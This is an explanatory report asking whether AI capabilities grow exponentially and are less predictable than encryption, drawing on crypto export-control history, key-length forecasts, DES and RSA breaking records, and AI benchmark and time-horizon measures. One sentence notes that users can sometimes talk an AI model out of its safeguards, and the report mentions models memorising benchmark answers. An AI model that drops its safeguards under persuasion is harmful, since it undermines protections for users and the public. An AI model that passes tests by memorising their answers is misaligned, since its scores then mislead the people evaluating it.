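# Whether AI capabilities grow exponentially, and whether they are less predictable than encryption

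## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. For about two decades, ending around 2000, the United States government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The restrictions collapsed, and people who oppose controls on artificial intelligence (AI) now cite this as a precedent. One reply is that the two technologies are too different to compare, because AI capabilities grow exponentially, which makes their future hard to predict, while encryption was stable and its progress was predictable. Whether this reply holds depends on how both technologies have developed and on what "exponential" and "predictable" mean.

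### The precedent and the reply

Before the 1970s the US government was almost the only user of encryption. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study, describes how this changed. Computer networks created a commercial need for secure messages, and academics invented a form of encryption that strangers could use with each other. The National Security Agency feared losing access to the foreign communications from which it gathered intelligence. Officials came to block foreign sales of encryption products above a certain strength, but exempted those for which someone held a spare decryption key for authorised requests. In 1996 a National Academies report concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. Legislation and free-speech lawsuits then weakened the controls, and within a few years little was left of them.

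In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic, a leading AI developer, to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) compare this order with the encryption controls of the 1990s "Crypto Wars". They write that those controls failed because knowledge spread through academic publication and open-source software while industry pressed for change. The usual lesson, they say, is that export controls work poorly on software that people can copy at almost no cost. Open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, raise the same problem.

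The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) challenged the encryption controls in court in the 1990s and now opposes the June directive on the same ground, that code is speech. CEPA's *Curbing Code* reports that the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, also treats the encryption restrictions as a cautionary tale for controls on open-source AI. Vermeer thinks the encryption controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, although the motivated users who worried officials most could still get it.

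On the other side, Winter and Bullock (2026) write in *Radical Optionality* that AI performance has improved exponentially "by some measures". They argue that this pace makes AI harder to govern because people are slow to accept what exponential growth implies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) makes the stronger claim that scaling laws, which link computing power to performance, predict an exponential increase in cognitive capabilities. Amodei runs Anthropic and so has a commercial stake in the matter. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, state without qualification that AI "is advancing exponentially".

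These writers mostly compare AI with things other than encryption. Winter and Bullock use COVID-19 and solar power as their examples of exponential growth that institutions misjudged, and O'Neill and colleagues compare AI with the growth of computer chips. Brianna Rosen, an Oxford researcher interviewed in Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before*, argues that the printing press, the Industrial Revolution and the internet are poor guides to AI's speed and scale. The full reply, which treats encryption as the stable counterpart, extends what these writers say, and it would be unfair to attribute it to any of them.

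Vermeer compares encryption with AI directly and finds two similarities. Both yield a non-physical end product that runs on physical hardware, and both have commercial and military uses that give the government a legitimate security interest. He also finds two differences. Encryption began in the public sector and found commercial uses later, and its spread probably posed smaller national-security risks than those people now discuss for AI. He does not list growth rate as a similarity or a difference. The omission proves little, since he offers his criteria as a selection, but it does show that he emphasizes other factors. He says the controls on encryption failed because the government and the private sector stopped agreeing on norms, and because nobody could contain algorithms and software.

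ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* also compares the two sets of controls and singles out a difference in how they are enforced.

Even if the growth claim is true, it does not answer the main point of the encryption precedent, because people can copy a model's parameters however quickly new models improve. Growth could still matter, because a copied AI model falls behind as newer ones appear, whereas a strong cipher stays useful until somebody breaks it. If AI improves fast enough, a control that only delays copying may be more useful for AI than it was for encryption.

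### Basic terms of encryption

*The Crypto Wars*, a set of Columbia University lecture slides, defines a cipher as a pair of mathematical functions. One uses a key to turn readable text into scrambled text, and the other turns it back. The key is a large random number. Designers assume that an enemy knows both functions, so secrecy depends entirely on the key. An attacker can always try every possible key, which is called brute-force search, but a good design has far more keys than anyone can try. The Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, has only 25 useful keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 41-bit key has twice as many. Cryptanalysis is the search for a way to break a cipher with less work than its designers intended.

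With an ordinary cipher, both parties need the same key and must first find a safe way to share it. Public-key cryptography avoids this problem by giving each person two keys, a published one that anyone can use to lock a message and a private one that unlocks it. Its security depends on a mathematical problem that is easy in one direction and apparently hard in the other. Anyone can multiply the primes 61 and 53 to get 3,233, but nobody has published a method by which ordinary computers can recover two suitably chosen primes from a product many hundreds of digits long. No one has proved that such a method does not exist. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, calls the mathematical assumptions behind public-key encryption shaky and warns that AI-assisted mathematics might break them.

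### Four kinds of curve

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. If it starts at *y*₀ and its doubling time is *T*, its value after time *t* is *y*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*). On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, exponential growth is a straight line. Exponential growth can be slow, as with savings at 2% annual interest, which take 35 years to double.

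Growth is faster than exponential when the doubling time keeps shrinking. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 5% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings then fit within 20 years, so the formula gives an infinite value at year 20. No real quantity can become infinite, so a trend of this form has to break before then.

A logistic curve looks exponential while it is far below its ceiling, because the ceiling hardly affects it there, and later levels off. With a ceiling *L*, its value is *L* / (1 + (*L*/*y*₀ − 1) × 2^(−*t*/*T*)). HKS Student Policy Review's *Wrangling with Explosive AI Growth* describes industrial expansion as an exponential rise that scarce resources and diminishing returns bent into an S-curve.

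The table follows three invented quantities that all start at 1 and reach 2, or within a hair of it, after one year.

| Years elapsed | Exponential, doubling yearly | Logistic, ceiling of 1,000 | Faster than exponential, each doubling 5% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 49 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | about 11,700 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | about 137 million |

After five years, the exponential and the logistic curve differ by about 3%, less than the error in many measurements. After fifteen years, the exponential is more than thirty times the logistic. A good fit to past data therefore may not show which curve growth will follow.

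In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies a second quantity by another fixed factor, and neither quantity has to be time. For example, if performance rises with the square root of computing power, four times the computing power gives twice the performance. Such a law produces exponential progress over time only while the input also grows exponentially. O'Neill and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading AI models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024. Under the square-root rule, performance would have doubled every ten to twelve months. If developers had stopped adding computing power, performance would have stopped improving even though the rule still held. Amodei's appeal to scaling laws depends on the same condition, because those laws relate performance to computing power but don't predict how much of it developers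 will buy.

### An exponential can be predictable

Predictability here means how closely forecasts match what happens, for a stated quantity over a stated period. By this definition, something can grow rapidly and still be predictable. Moore's law, to which O'Neill and colleagues compare AI, is the rule of thumb that chipmakers double the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. It held roughly for decades, so transistor counts grew exponentially and were, for most of that time, among the easier things in technology to forecast. An engineer could use the rule to plan for a chip with 32 times as many transistors in ten years.

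Solar power shows that steady growth does not guarantee good forecasts. Winter and Bullock recount that the International Energy Agency underestimated solar growth for over a decade, repeatedly predicting that it would level off or fall while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year. At that rate a quantity doubles in just over three years and grows about ninefold in ten. Extending the past data in a straight line on a logarithmic scale would have produced better forecasts. This is easier to see in hindsight, since the agency was in effect betting on a logistic curve, and other trends have turned into one. The forecasts failed more because of the method than because of the growth itself, so a claim that AI is unpredictable needs to specify the forecasting method.

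The choice of quantity also changes how large an error looks. Suppose something doubles every eight months, but a forecaster thinks it doubles every seven. After six years, the forecast is about 2.4 times too high. The same mistake looks smaller when measured in time, because the forecaster expects a thousandfold increase after 70 months and it happens after 80.

"Unpredictable" can also describe how a system behaves on a given day. Galligan, in *Backdoors Don't Care Who Walks Through*, compares a request to loosen an AI model's safeguards with a request for a secret way into a cipher, but says the two differ because encryption is "deterministic" and modern AI is "probabilistic". With a cipher, either you have the key or you don't, while users can sometimes talk an AI model out of its constraints. This difference doesn't directly affect whether anyone can foresee how capable the systems will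 be in three years, just as not knowing how a coin will land doesn't stop anyone from forecasting the share of heads in a million tosses.

### Three claims in one

Taken apart, the reply makes three claims, each of which could fail without the others.

1. AI capability grows exponentially. The evidence for this has to name a measure and a period, and the exponential has to fit better than its rivals. O'Neill and colleagues fit data for 2019 to 2025 and find that the difficulty of the tasks AI models can complete doubled about every seven months. They go on to say that AI systems become more than three times as capable each year. That second statement assumes that a task twice as difficult on their scale takes twice the capability, which the data cannot show, and they themselves note that the trend may not carry over to real-world tasks.

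2. Encryption did not grow exponentially. Here too everything depends on the quantity. Schneier (2026), in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, points out that one more bit in a key costs the defender very little and doubles the attacker's work. Encryption therefore has an exponential at its centre, but it runs along the length of the key and not along the calendar. If attackers' computing power doubles every two years, a defender can cancel the gain by adding one bit every two years. What looks like stability may be two exponentials that offset each other. Schneier also separates the mathematics of encryption from the computer systems around it, where attackers and defenders run a fast arms race and the advantage can change hands overnight. The calm picture of encryption fits the mathematics at best.

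3. AI is therefore harder to forecast. Moore's law shows that the "therefore" does not follow from exponential growth alone. AI might still be harder to forecast, but for other reasons. Winter and Bullock supply one that has nothing to do with the shape of the curve: AI systems may have abilities that even their makers do not know about at first. Amodei's argument, by contrast, is mainly about speed. He writes that people in his position "could see clearly where the exponential was going", and that the trouble is that Congress can take several years to act. A legislature can be too slow for a technology whose course everyone foresees.

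### What a forecast is about

A forecast about AI may concern a trend, a particular ability, a date or an effect on society, and a good record on one does not guarantee a good record on the others. Someone could correctly forecast a trend, such as a seven-month doubling time, and still be surprised by which abilities models gain along the way, like finding an unknown flaw in a web browser.

O'Neill and colleagues report that the median prediction on the forecasting platform Metaculus for the first "general AI system" was 2062 in 2020 and 2032 in April 2026, so the expected date moved thirty years earlier in about six years. Nobody can score either prediction yet, but anyone who planned around the first would by now have had to replace that plan.

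Social effects are even harder to predict. O'Neill and colleagues describe five scenarios for world income per person up to 2050, ranging from explosive growth through modest gains to human extinction. They attribute much of this range to disagreement over whether AI will match people at almost any intellectual task. Similarly, Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help to produce biological weapons, but didn't know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it.

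The same categories apply to encryption. The cost of trying every key is a trend, the discovery of a mathematical shortcut against a given cipher is a particular event, and the year of that discovery is a date. Encryption also had social effects, including some that the officials who wrote the export controls presumably did not intend. Vermeer notes that manufacturers built deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption into technical standards, and that researchers were still finding the resulting security holes in 2023. A fair comparison uses the same kind of quantity for both technologies. Comparing the steady cost of searching for a key with the unknown effect of AI on employment makes AI look less predictable, but that result comes from the choice of quantities.

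This report starts with encryption because it has a long record, and many old forecasts about it can now be checked. For AI, we need to choose a measure of capability before fitting a curve, and fit the curve before judging past forecasts. We then examine whether abilities appear suddenly even when the overall trend is smooth, and whether the computing power and money behind the trend can keep growing. AI's own discoveries about ciphers come next, since they could change how predictable encryption seems. Whether governments should plan as if AI progress were unpredictable depends on all of these answers.

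## How predictable encryption has been

"Progress" in encryption could mean stronger ciphers in use, less effort needed to break them, or wider use of encryption. These three have changed so differently that encryption can look static or turbulent depending on which we pick.

The strength of the ciphers in use has moved in steps. In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM had designed and the National Security Agency had modified. DES kept its 56-bit key for two decades, and in 1998 EFF cited a count of 747 encryption products that contained it, between a third and half of the market. The successor to DES, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), has keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits, so the standard key length rose by at least 72 bits at once.

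The cost of breaking DES fell throughout those two decades, because the number of keys stayed the same while computers became cheaper. Meanwhile, as Vermeer describes, encryption spread from government to banking, online shopping and health care, although export rules limited most mass-market software sold abroad to 40-bit keys. The cost of breaking a cipher is the most useful of the three for a comparison with AI, because cryptographers published numerical forecasts of it that we can check.

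### The arithmetic of key length

A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, or about 7.2 × 10^16. An attacker who tries them one by one will, on average, find the right key halfway through. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, which was the popular reading of Moore's law in the 1990s, the defender must add one bit every 18 months to keep pace. Keeping a message equally safe for 20 years therefore takes 20 / 1.5 = 13.3 extra bits, rounded up to 14.

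*Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) used this rule to recommend key lengths. The seven authors included Whitfield Diffie, who co-invented public-key cryptography, and Ronald Rivest, who co-invented RSA, its best-known form. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for companies affected by the export rules, supported the meeting that led to the report.

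The group started from what different attackers could afford. With a $400 programmable chip, a hobbyist would need an average of five hours to find a 40-bit key and 38 years to find a 56-bit one. An intelligence agency with $300 million of custom chips could find a 56-bit DES key in 12 seconds, but a 75-bit key would take it about 70 days and $19 million per key. The group set 75 bits as the minimum for 1996, added 14 bits to allow for 20 years of faster computers, and recommended at least 90.

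They also applied the rule backwards and found that a 75-bit key in 1996 corresponded to a 61-bit key in 1975, when IBM's design for DES first appeared. By their figures, five more bits would have made DES just strong enough to resist attackers at the time.

### Why the defender can stay ahead

Blaze and colleagues point out that encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key, and that preparing the material, for instance by compressing sound or images, often takes far more than either. But lengthening the key from 56 bits to 128 multiplies the work of a brute-force search by 2^72, or about 5 × 10^21. If computing power doubles every 18 months, attackers need 108 years to make up the difference.

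This also makes forecasting errors easy to guard against. If a designer underestimates future attackers' computing power by a factor of a thousand, ten spare bits make up the difference. Designers therefore didn't need accurate forecasts as long as they overestimated attackers, and Blaze and colleagues note that many cryptographers would recommend keys at least twice as long as brute-force search requires. Some of encryption's reputation for predictability probably comes from this margin. A designer has to include the margin from the start, because an eavesdropper can store a message today and break it when computers improve.

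In public-key cryptography, each bit added to the key adds less security than it would in an ordinary cipher. Anyone who can factor the product of primes in an RSA key can break it, and the best factoring methods are far faster than trying every possible factor. Lenstra and Verheul (2001), in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, use a standard formula for the running time of the number field sieve, the fastest published factoring method. By that formula, lengthening an RSA key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits makes it roughly 2^30 times harder to factor, the same gain an ordinary cipher gets from 30 extra bits.

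Longer RSA keys are also slower to use. Lenstra and Verheul calculated that with a key three times as long as 1,024 bits, encryption would take 9 times as long and decryption 27 times as long. They expected faster processors to make up for the slowdown within a few years, except perhaps in small devices such as smartcards.

### A forecast to 2050

Lenstra and Verheul recommended key lengths for each year up to 2050. They said that they were not trying to predict the future, only to work out which keys would be acceptable if trends continued. Their main assumptions were these:

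- DES gave businesses enough protection until 1982. Breaking it with ordinary computers took about 500,000 Mips Years, where one Mips Year is a year's work by a VAX 11/780, a minicomputer of the late 1970s.
- The computing power and memory that a dollar buys double every 18 months.
- Attackers' budgets double every ten years, as the US gross national product had roughly done.
- Better mathematics halves the work of breaking RSA every 18 months, on top of the gains from hardware.
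- Nobody finds a shortcut against the ordinary ciphers in use. If somebody does, users switch to another cipher.

The minimum key length for an ordinary cipher in year *y* is 56 + (*y* − 1982) × (12/18 + 1/10) bits, which grows by about three bits every four years. RSA key lengths rise much faster, because attackers benefit from advances in both hardware and mathematics, and each extra bit adds less security.

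| Year | Ordinary cipher, minimum bits | RSA, minimum bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 56 | 417 |
| 1996 | 67 | 810 |
| 2016 | 83 | 1,664 |
| 2026 | 90 | 2,236 |
| 2040 | 101 | 3,214 |

For 2016, Blaze and colleagues recommended 90 bits, while Lenstra and Verheul's figure was 83. The two groups expected nearly the same rate of growth, but Blaze and colleagues measured safety against a $300 million intelligence agency, while Lenstra and Verheul measured it against what businesses had trusted in 1982. The gap reflects how much protection each group thought users should want, so it is little evidence of how well either could forecast.

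Actual recommendations for ordinary ciphers have moved well past both. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry, 2020) lists a minimum of 112 bits up to 2030 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and 128 bits from the French and German security agencies. By Lenstra and Verheul's formula, nobody would need 128 bits until the mid-2070s. For RSA, NIST and the French agency accept 2,048 bits up to 2030, fewer than the 2,493 bits the 2001 forecast gives for that year, although the German agency already asks for 3,000.

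### How the forecasts for DES turned out

In 1977 Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed a $20 million machine that would find a DES key in 12 hours. In 1980 Diffie corrected the estimate to $50 million and two days. Lenstra and Verheul scale the corrected design down to $1 million, which lengthens the search to 100 days, then apply 13 years of Moore's law to get about six hours for 1993. That year the cryptographer Michael Wiener published a detailed $1 million design that would take 3.5 hours, so the extrapolation was off by a factor of less than two.

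The same calculation gives 0.6 hours for 1998. Curtin and Dolske (1998) report in *A Brute Force Search of DES Keyspace* that Wiener's updated design of late 1997 would have taken 35 minutes. These are close matches, but they compare one paper design with another, because nobody had publicly built such a machine.

In January 1997 RSA Data Security, a company that sold encryption products, began offering prizes for finding DES keys. Curtin and Dolske helped lead the first successful search, in which volunteers ran a program on their computers' idle time. EFF (1999) gives the times for all four contests.

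| Contest won | Equipment | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| June 1997 | Volunteers' computers | 96 days |
| February 1998 | Volunteers' computers | 41 days |
| July 1998 | EFF's purpose-built machine, costing under $250,000 | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | EFF's machine and nearly 100,000 PCs | 22 hours 15 minutes |

Luck affects these times. In a message forwarded to a cryptography mailing list (Young, 1999, *NIST Credits Deep Crack*), NIST noted that EFF's machine found the key in July 1998 after testing only a quarter of the keys, so an average search would have taken twice as long. Tech Monitor reported that the 1999 team was also lucky, finding the key after 24% of the search.

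The number of keys tested per second is a better measure. The volunteers of 1997 reached just under 7 billion on their best day, EFF's machine managed about 88 billion a year later, and the combined effort of January 1999 reached 245 billion. That is a 35-fold rise in 19 months, when Moore's law would have given a little more than a doubling. The rise came from EFF paying for custom chips and many more people joining in, not from a sudden improvement in chips. A forecaster who knew exactly how fast chips would improve could not have predicted when either change would happen.

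EFF's machine was also slower than the trend implied. Lenstra and Verheul put its hardware cost at $130,000 and its average search time at 112 hours, whereas their extrapolation gives 4.6 hours for that money. This 24-fold error amounts to less than five bits of key, or about seven years of hardware progress. Paul Kocher, the machine's principal designer, told them the project was so small that doubling its budget would have quadrupled the machine's speed. According to Rambus, a chip company, one-time research and design took most of the total budget.

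Blaze and colleagues recall that many people expected from the beginning that DES would be exceedingly vulnerable before the end of the century. They were right, but the government was slower to accept that DES was vulnerable. When EFF built its machine, officials were still claiming that decrypting a single DES message would take months on multimillion-dollar computer networks. Six months after the machine won its contest, NIST announced that it could "no longer support the use of the DES for many applications".

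All of this concerns public attempts. Lenstra and Verheul thought it safe to assume that unpublished work was many years ahead. They tell a story that after Wiener presented his 1993 design, somebody offered him a similar five-year-old machine for 85% of the price. The story may be a joke, but a cipher could still be broken in secret before anyone breaks it publicly.

### How the forecasts for factoring turned out

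The best-known failed prediction about encryption is Rivest's 1977 estimate that factoring a number about the size of RSA-129, a 129-digit challenge number, would take quadrillions of years. A team of volunteers factored RSA-129 in 1994.

Faster computers explain only a small part of the error. If computer speed doubles every 18 months, computers become about 2,600 times faster in seventeen years. Ten thousand such machines would still need about 40 million years to do the work estimated at one quadrillion years. Better factoring methods account for the rest, unless the estimate was much too high even for the methods of 1977.

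By the time Lenstra and Verheul wrote, mathematicians had improved factoring so often that the improvements looked like a trend. They list more than a dozen since the early 1970s, including the quadratic sieve and the number field sieve, and judge that over 25 years these had helped attackers about as much as faster hardware had. Nobody could have predicted the next idea, but averaging over many ideas gave a usable rate, so they assumed that the work of breaking RSA would halve every 18 months.

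Factoring RSA-129 took at most 5,000 Mips Years in 1994. From that figure, their formula and rate of improvement predict about 15,000 Mips Years for factoring a 512-bit number in 1999. The actual factoring that August took fewer than 10,000, so the prediction was fairly close. A prediction based instead on the first factoring of a 100-digit number, in 1988, is fewer than 500 Mips Years, about twenty times too low. Such errors barely affect the recommended key lengths, since a factor of twenty changes the RSA length for 2020 by less than a tenth.

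The record after 2001 is a fairer test, because the forecasters had not seen it. Lenstra and Verheul's assumptions imply that between 1999 and 2020, attackers' capacity would double 14 times from better hardware and another 14 times from better mathematics. By their formula, the budget that factored a 512-bit number in 1999 should have factored one of about 1,170 bits in 2020. Public factoring fell far short of that. In 2020 researchers factored RSA-250, a 250-digit number of about 830 bits. With the methods of 1999, factoring an 830-bit number takes nearly 40,000 times as much work as factoring a 512-bit one, and the assumed hardware gains alone would have let attackers do 16,000 times as much work for the same money.

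We shouldn't count this as a plain failure. The two authors deliberately overestimated attackers, because a key that is too short can be disastrous while one that is too long does little harm. Factoring records also depend on the few teams that attempt them and how much each spends. Even so, the steady mathematical progress of 1970 to 1999 doesn't seem to have continued at the same rate, at least in public. Anyone who had assumed it would continue would have overestimated attackers, which is the safer mistake.

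### Sudden breaks

Advances in factoring weakened RSA gradually, and users could respond with longer keys. Other systems have failed all at once, to attacks that longer keys do little to stop. Lenstra and Verheul give two examples from before 2001. In the 1980s, a new type of attack broke the then popular systems based on the knapsack problem, which is to find which items from a list add up to a given total. Later, three independent groups found an easy way to break systems that used one special class of elliptic curves.

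Hash functions are an example of how such a break affects a forecast. A hash function condenses a message of any length into a short fingerprint, which people use to sign documents and check files. It fails if someone can produce two messages with the same fingerprint. Finding such a pair by the generic method takes about 2^(*x*/2) attempts for a fingerprint of *x* bits, so a 160-bit hash function should be as strong as an 80-bit key. SHA-1, a 160-bit US standard, was therefore adequate until 2013 according to Lenstra and Verheul's table.

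In 2005 a team led by the cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang published a shortcut against SHA-1, a year after finding matching fingerprints for an older function, MD5. Researchers produced two files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint in 2017. The forecast was about right on computing power but gave the wrong date for SHA-1 because it assumed that nobody would find a shortcut. Lenstra and Verheul had stated that assumption and advised people to stop using the function if the assumption failed.

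Two later breaks came with equally little warning. In 2013 Antoine Joux and others found much faster ways to solve the discrete logarithm problem, which is related to factoring, in certain number systems. This made some newer public-key schemes insecure but didn't affect the common ones. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a scheme that NIST was still considering as a future standard, in about an hour on a single processor core. Cryptographers had studied SIKE for years, so surviving years of expert study is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem.

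In Lenstra and Verheul's experience, nearly all encryption failures came from weak passwords or badly designed protocols (the rules by which computers exchange messages) rather than from mathematical breaks. They describe networks that accepted 14-character passwords but split each one into two seven-character halves and handled them separately. If the characters are random letters and digits, a 14-character password is about as strong as an 83-bit key, but the two separate halves are together only about as strong as a 43-bit key. That 40-bit loss helped attackers as much as 60 years of Moore's law would have, and no forecast of computing power would have included it.

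### Quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer would break RSA and the other public-key systems now in common use. Quantum computers use quantum-mechanical effects to solve certain problems, including factoring, in far fewer steps than an ordinary computer. They would do much less damage to ordinary ciphers, which longer keys can adequately protect. In 2001 Lenstra and Verheul said it was unclear whether quantum computers were feasible at all, and left them out of their forecast.

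Post-quantum cryptography aims to replace the vulnerable systems before quantum computers can break them. Its public-key methods run on ordinary computers but depend on mathematical problems that quantum computers are not known to solve quickly. NIST published its first standards for such methods in 2024. SIKE, a candidate for the same purpose, was broken without a quantum computer. Moving to post-quantum methods thus protects against an expected danger but means relying on newer mathematics.

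Estimates of the size of quantum computer needed to break RSA have fallen quickly. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million qubits running for less than a week. The number of qubits required fell by a factor of at least 20 in six years because researchers found better theoretical methods. A forecast of when RSA will be broken has to combine that trend with the growth of quantum computers, and neither has a record like the one Moore's law had by 1996.

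### Predictable hardware, unpredictable mathematics

The cost of a brute-force search was predictable because it depended on the price of computing, which fell through the work of thousands of engineers at many companies. No single invention mattered much. A mathematical break can come from two people with one idea, and there may be no earlier partial results to extrapolate from. Factoring lies between the two. Many separate ideas produced a fairly regular trend for 25 years, and then public factoring records fell behind it.

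The claim that encryption was stable and predictable is therefore true of brute-force search but not of how long a particular cipher lasts. Pimpale's warning about AI-assisted mathematics concerns cipher lifetimes, which were never predictable.

Computing power grew exponentially and predictably, as transistor counts did, and cryptographers planned for it with one line of arithmetic. They also knew exactly how much each doubling weakened a cipher, and they could guard against their own errors by adding a few bits to the key.

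## Choosing a measure of AI capability

In encryption, adding one bit to a key doubles the work of a brute-force search, whatever the cipher. AI capability has no comparable unit, so researchers have to construct a measure, and how they construct it partly determines whether progress looks like an S-curve, a straight line or an exponential. Most arguments about the pace of AI rely on scores from a single benchmark, an index that combines many benchmarks, or the length of the tasks a model can complete.

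### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks. Developers usually score a model by the percentage it solves. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, has 500 problems that programmers reported in open-source Python projects. The model gets the project's code and a description of the problem, and has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests.

When the benchmark came out, the best result with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 33%. In a comment on the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), Aaron Staley put the record at about 64% in April 2025 and 75% that August. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 81% in November. The record rose by about four points a month at first and about two a month by the end. Because scores cannot exceed 100%, the gains had to slow eventually, even if models kept improving at the same rate.

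Faulty tests put the practical maximum score below 100%. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and reported that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, so a record of 81% left very little room for improvement. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and a model that has memorised the expected fix can pass even a faulty test. Because faulty tests lower scores while memorised answers raise them, the last few points are almost impossible to interpret. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability.

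Researchers call this stage saturation. They usually respond by building a harder benchmark, on which scores start near zero and trace a new S.

Scores are hard to interpret even in the middle of the range. If one person gets six answers right on a maths test and another gets four, the first is not 50% better at maths. The essay *General capability* uses this example to argue that a small rise in a benchmark score can reflect a large gain in ability, and a large rise a small gain. The size of the rise depends on how many problems of each difficulty the test's designers happened to include.

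### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Old models never took the newest tests, and new models get nearly full marks on the old ones, so no single benchmark can follow progress for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines dozens of benchmarks to get around this. Its method, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes, comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

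1 / (1 + e^(−*α* × (*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score changes with capability around that point. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, a model needs to gain about 35 index points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, with a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13.

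The program estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes from the table of scores by finding the values that together best reproduce it. If the same models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the second must be harder, and a new model that does well on the second must be more capable than they are, even if it never took the first. The program doesn't use release dates or computing power, so any regular trend over time comes from the scores. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% are little help in estimating how capable it is.

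The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope. Adding 1,000 to every capability and difficulty would therefore leave the predicted scores unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving every slope. This means the scale's zero and unit are conventions, as they are for temperature in degrees Celsius. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, though it has said these anchors may change. Because the zero is arbitrary, the 20-point difference doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

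Comparing two gains makes sense, within limits. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This assumes that scores follow the logistic formula above. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, presents the formula as the simplest statistical choice, under which scores rise roughly in proportion to capability except near the ends of a benchmark's range. A different formula could fit the same scores while stretching some parts of the scale and squeezing others. For this reason, *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increment of intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The essay adds that people create benchmarks in response to current models, so the measure changes as the models do.

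By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-4 scored about 126 (March 2023), OpenAI's o1 about 142 (December 2024), GPT-5 150 (August 2025) and GPT-6 Astra 167 (September 2026). The top score rose 25 points in the 21 months from o1 to Astra, or about 14 a year, and stayed close to a straight line over that period. The rise from GPT-4 to o1 was slower.

Two companies' internal figures are higher. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Anthropic's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders cannot check this figure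 because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that the pace has not changed, apart from one jump, but that the unreleased models make this much harder to argue. Whether the line is still straight may therefore depend on whether we count unreleased models.

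### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in human working time. It introduced the method in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), after finding that the time a task takes a human expert strongly predicts whether a model can do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years' experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed.
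2. It gives the model the same tasks, with tools for writing and running code, and lets it try each one six times. A program scores the results, and reviewers look for cheating.
3. It fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. Going from one hour to two therefore counts as the same step as going from eight hours to sixteen.
4. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the model's time horizon.

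A horizon of two hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, it looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

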